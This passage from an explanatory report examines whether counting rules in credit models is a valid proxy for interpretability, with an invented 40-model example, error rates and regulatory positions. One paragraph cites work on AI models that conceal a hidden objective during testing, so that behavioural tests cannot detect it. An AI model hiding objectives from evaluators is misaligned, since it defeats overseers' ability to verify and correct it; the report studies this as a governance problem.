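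| Agreement with related measures | Do models with fewer rules also do better on other signs of understanding? | For the same models, measure how quickly people predict decisions and whether they can say what would change one |
| Independence from unrelated measures | Does the count stay the same when something irrelevant changes? | Print identical models in several formats, and check whether the count mainly tracks accuracy or the size of the dataset |
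| Prediction of the outcome | Do people with shorter models do the real task better? | Give validators models of different lengths with planted errors, and record how many they find |

A simple rule count does badly on coverage because it treats "missed two payments" and "stability index below 0.4" as equal. It also does badly on independence because a developer can change the number of conditions by printing the same decision tree as rules. The evidence on prediction is mixed. In the apartment experiments, people predicted a smaller visible model's outputs more accurately but were no better at correcting its mistakes.

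Li and colleagues add a check for incremental validity, which is whether a proxy adds anything to simpler measures. If the number of distinct inputs alone predicted understanding just as well, a regulator would gain nothing by also counting rules.

Reliability is separate from all of these tests. Two inspectors will nearly always agree on how many rules a printed list contains, but their agreement doesn't show that the count measures interpretability. Caban makes a similar point about AI benchmarks, where judges who score the same distorted data can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Reliability matters more in the human studies, where graders need to agree on, for example, whether a loan officer has explained a refusal correctly. For scores that decide compliance, Caban proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

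### Designing a validation study

The regulator first has to specify how to calculate the proxy, including whether a definition counts as a rule and how to treat an index that a lender bought from a vendor. Several teams could test these instructions by independently scoring the same models. A proxy for neural networks might fail this test, because Mahale found that the measured size of a circuit depends heavily on the analyst's settings.

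The regulator also has to name an audience and a task. A study in which validators look for planted errors provides evidence about validators. To support a claim about applicants, a study would have to recruit people like them and ask what would have reversed a refusal.

The study then needs results from people using many models, ideally dozens. The apartment experiments compared only two sizes, which is too few to set a limit. The study would vary the models' length separately from how easy their inputs are to understand, and it would assign people to models at random so that the most experienced loan officers don't all get the shortest ones.

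### Why 70% agreement isn't enough

Finally, the regulator needs to know how often a proposed threshold is wrong. In the following invented example, a regulator tests 40 credit models with loan officers and compares the results with a limit on the number of rules.

| | Passes the human simulation test | Fails the human simulation test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the rule limit | 18 | 7 | 25 |
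| Exceeds the rule limit | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The limit and the human test agree on 28 of the 40 models, or 70%. But a supervisor who relies on the limit alone approves the 25 models that meet it, including 7 (28%) that loan officers don't understand. The limit still helps somewhat, since loan officers don't understand 42.5% of all 40 models.

A regulator can't detect this problem from the agreement rate alone. Suppose a stricter limit accepts only 11 models, all of which pass the human test, and rejects 12 others that would also have passed. It agrees with the human test on the 11 accepted models and the 17 that fail, so its agreement rate is also 70%. But it never approves a model that loan officers don't understand. A regulator worried about bad approvals would choose the stricter limit, while one worried about unfairly rejecting good models might not.

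The 28% is also imprecise. With only 25 accepted models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 48%. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of accepted models fail, the regulator would need to test at least 29 accepted models with no failures.

These figures come from models whose developers weren't trying to meet the limit, so the regulator has to repeat the study once developers start trying. Suppose developers start packing their rules, and 80 of the next 100 models would fail the human test. If good and bad models meet the limit at the same rates as before, the regulator would approve about 16 models that loan officers understand and 33 that they don't, so two-thirds of approvals would be mistakes. The true share would probably be higher, because packing rules also makes it easier for a bad model to meet the limit.

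*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem in AI benchmarking. Some methods estimate a model's benchmark score from a small subset of the questions, but these estimates fail for the best-performing models, so a developer who optimises the estimate may overlook the best model.

To repeat the study, the regulator could pay one group of developers to meet the limit and ask another group only for accurate models, then test both sets on new loan officers. It would also have to keep testing models after adopting the limit. Schultzberg points out that a company that stops running A/B tests on high-scoring changes can no longer tell whether those changes help users, and recommends random audits. Similarly, a supervisor who tested only the models that exceed the limit could not tell whether the models that meet it are interpretable.

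### Three positions on what to accept

Some people would accept a weak proxy for screening. A supervisor with 1,000 models and time to examine 50 has to choose which ones, and even the invented rule limit is better than choosing with no information. Statistical methods can also use an easily computed measure without assuming it is accurate. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) combines predictions for every case with true outcomes for a few. In large samples, the resulting estimates are at least as precise as those from the true outcomes alone.

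In a simplified version of the idea, the supervisor picks 50 of the 1,000 models at random and tests them on people, and 60% of the models pass. Of the sample, 70% meet the rule limit, compared with 62% of all 1,000, so short models happen to be overrepresented. In the invented study, the pass rate was 39 percentage points higher among models that met the limit. The supervisor can use this difference to lower the estimate by 0.39 × 8, or about 3 points, to 57%. If rule count were unrelated to understanding, the correction would be zero. The result estimates the pass rate for the whole market, so no individual lender could use it to show that its own model is interpretable.

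Others would accept only direct tests with people. They can point out that validating a proxy requires the human tests it was supposed to replace. At 100 minutes of combined participant time per model, as in the earlier example, validating a limit on the number of rules with 40 models would take about 67 hours. The regulator would have to repeat this work for each audience, so the proxy would save time only if many lenders used it.

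This is a strong argument for testing any individual model that makes important decisions. But a lender can also manipulate a human test, for example by choosing easy cases or coaching the participants, so the supervisor should control the choice of cases and the preparation of participants. If the law is meant to have people catch a model's mistakes, forward simulation is also only a proxy.

A third group would drop interpretability evidence and rely on outcome testing and accountability. Regulators approve some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials show that patients benefit. A supervisor could likewise run a credit model on thousands of past and invented applicants, measure its errors, compare refusal rates between groups, and hold a named executive responsible for the results. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports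 that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than human involvement in the process. Their view fits this position, though it isn't the same as dropping interpretability evidence.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, consider behavioural tests sufficient for claims about bias, robustness and whether a model has a particular ability, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during testing can produce the same results as one without a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from inside the model for such claims, though they don't think interpretability methods are mature enough to provide it on their own. A short description of the network wouldn't be enough either, since it could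 leave out the part that encodes a hidden objective.

For an ordinary credit model, outcome testing is probably better evidence of accuracy and fairness than any complexity measure. But it doesn't show a refused applicant why the lender said no, so it can't replace an explanation that the law requires.

The three positions conflict less once the use of the count is clear, because the harm from a misleading count varies so much.

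| Use of the rule count | What happens if it misleads | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which models to inspect first | The supervisor inspects models in a worse order | A fixed calculation, plus random inspections of models with low counts |
| Estimating how many models in a market people understand | The estimate gains little or no precision | Human tests on a random sample of models |
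| Supporting a human test in a validation file | Little, if the human test is sound | A fixed calculation and a description of what it leaves out |
| Approving a model without a human test | People rely on a model they don't understand | All four validity tests, known error rates for the audience and task, and a repeat after developers aim at the limit |
| Creating a presumption of compliance | The same mistake can affect every provider that uses the standard, and authorities have to rebut the presumption | The evidence needed for approval, for every type of model and audience the standard covers, plus continuing random audits |
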